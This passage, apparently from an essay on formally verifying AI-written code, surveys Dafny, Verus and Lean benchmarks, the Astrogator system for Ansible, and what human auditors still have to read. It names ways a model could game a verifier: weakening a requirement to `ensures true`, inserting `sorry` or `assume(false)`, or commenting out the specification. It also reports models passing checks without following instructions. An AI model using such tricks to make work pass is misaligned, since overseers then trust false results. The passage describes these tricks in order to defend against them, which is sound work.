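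The model receives a file with blanks for the code and the proof, and software inserts its answers into the blanks. This keeps the model from replacing a difficult requirement with `ensures true`. The software also rejects answers that contain known ways around the checker, such as Lean's `sorry` or the line `assume(false)`, which lets the verifier prove anything. Where possible, the researchers marked functions in the specification as usable only in proofs, so that the model's code couldn't call them to get the answer. They also worried that a model might open a comment in one blank and close it in the next, commenting out the specification between them, but no model did this.

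Each model had five attempts at most tasks. The usual headline figures are in the last column, which counts a task as solved if any of the nine models solved it:

| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 68% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82% |
| Verus | 31% (GPT-5) | 44% |
| Lean | 18% (GPT-5) | 27% |

The precautions stopped models from changing the specifications, but some specifications were already faulty. The researchers examined a sample of the successful answers by hand and found that roughly 9% had a specification that was too weak, and another 15% had one that was poorly translated from another language. Where a weak specification allowed a trivial program, the models sometimes wrote one, which isn't cheating because the program met the specification.

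*AlgoVeri* (2026) tested newer models on harder tasks: 77 classical algorithms, each with matching specifications in all three languages. With eight rounds of repairs, GPT-5.3 Codex solved 43% in Dafny and 12% in each of Verus and Lean. Gemini 3 Flash's Dafny score fell by about 15% once the researchers excluded programs that passed the verifier without following the instructions. These scores are already dated, since the system in *Inductive Deductive Synthesis* (2026) hit its per-task limit on only 12 of the same 77 problems, and on 41 of 778 across seven benchmarks. This suggests that models will soon be able to prove most programs of this size. They will be just as able to prove that a program meets a faulty specification.

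### Asking users to confirm a formal request

Bursuc and colleagues could prepare specifications because they were building a benchmark. Most people who ask a model for a program can't write a specification or read one written in Dafny. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a formal language close enough to English that users can check specifications themselves.

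Their system, Astrogator, is for Ansible, a language that administrators use to set up and maintain many computers from one machine, the controller. Suppose an administrator wants to collect certain files from a remote computer. The formal version is:

```
copy files with glob="*.war" from remote /tmp to controller /backup
```

An administrator can read this and notice if the direction is wrong. It also has an exact meaning, so software can compare it with what a generated program would do. Astrogator fills in technical details from a list its developers prepared, so users don't need to know, for instance, that Debian's package for the Python library numpy is called `python3-numpy`.

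The evaluation of Astrogator used 21 tasks. Six models each wrote ten programs per task, 1,260 in total, and tests on real operating systems showed that only 334 were correct.

| | Accepted by Astrogator | Rejected by Astrogator |
|---|---|---|
| 334 correct programs | 277 (83%) | 57 (17%) |
| 926 incorrect programs | 70 (8%) | 856 (92%) |

Astrogator accepted 347 programs, of which 277 (80%) were correct. Of the 70 incorrect ones, 49 came from a single task, copying a file from one place to another on the remote computer. The models tended to copy the file from the controller instead, and none of their 60 programs for this task was correct. Excluding it, 93% of the accepted programs were correct.

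Astrogator accepted these programs because they would work if the controller happened to have an identical file. It lists such assumptions for the user, and 61 of the 70 wrongly accepted programs depended on one. An attentive user could have rejected them, but the experiment didn't include user review.

The 80% also depends on how good the models are. Most of these models were small, and only 27% of their programs were correct. If a better model got 90% right and Astrogator's acceptance rates stayed the same, 99% of the accepted programs would be correct. But the rates might change, since a better model's remaining mistakes could be harder to detect.

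The experiment did not test the main idea, because the researchers wrote all the formal requests by hand and no users tried to confirm them. In a complete system, a model would translate the user's English into a formal request, and the user would have to catch its mistakes. There could be many, since fewer than half of the models' formal translations in Shashank's hardware tests matched the intended meaning. Councilman and colleagues expect their approach to work best for specialized languages such as Ansible, where users already have words for most of what a program can do.

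### What a person still has to read

*Asking the Right Question* (2026) compares this kind of reading to checking a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The proof is too long and difficult for most people to check, but the theorem is short. If Lean has accepted the proof, a person only has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as Fermat's. The post adds that a valid proof of a wrong statement is worse than no proof.

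CC cites an estimate that 95% to 99% of a formal project needs no human review, which would cut the reading by a factor of 20 to 100. The time saved is probably smaller, because the remaining lines need the most thought. For example, a reader could easily overlook that `r in nums` was missing from the definition of `IsLargest`, and the rest would still look reasonable.

In *Proof Assistants in the Age of AI*, de Moura warns against relying on a model to explain the formal statement in plain English, because the explanation could be wrong exactly where a mistake matters most. He calls the formal statement "the trust anchor" and wants proof languages to be readable enough for people to check it directly. Astrogator avoids the problem in a similar way, by having the user confirm the same text that the verifier uses.

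An auditor of lean-zip would have to read the round-trip theorem, including its size limit, and decide whether it covers the intended use. The theorem is unusually easy to read because it only compares the output with the original data. If the auditor also needs to know that other programs can open the files, the theorem would have to include a formal description of the zlib format, and somebody would have to check that description against the official one. The auditor should also check that no proof contains a `sorry` or an unexpected assumption; Lean can list these automatically.

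The auditor can skip the proofs and most of the code they cover. No theorems cover the archive parser, so the auditor has to read and test it like any other program that takes untrusted files.
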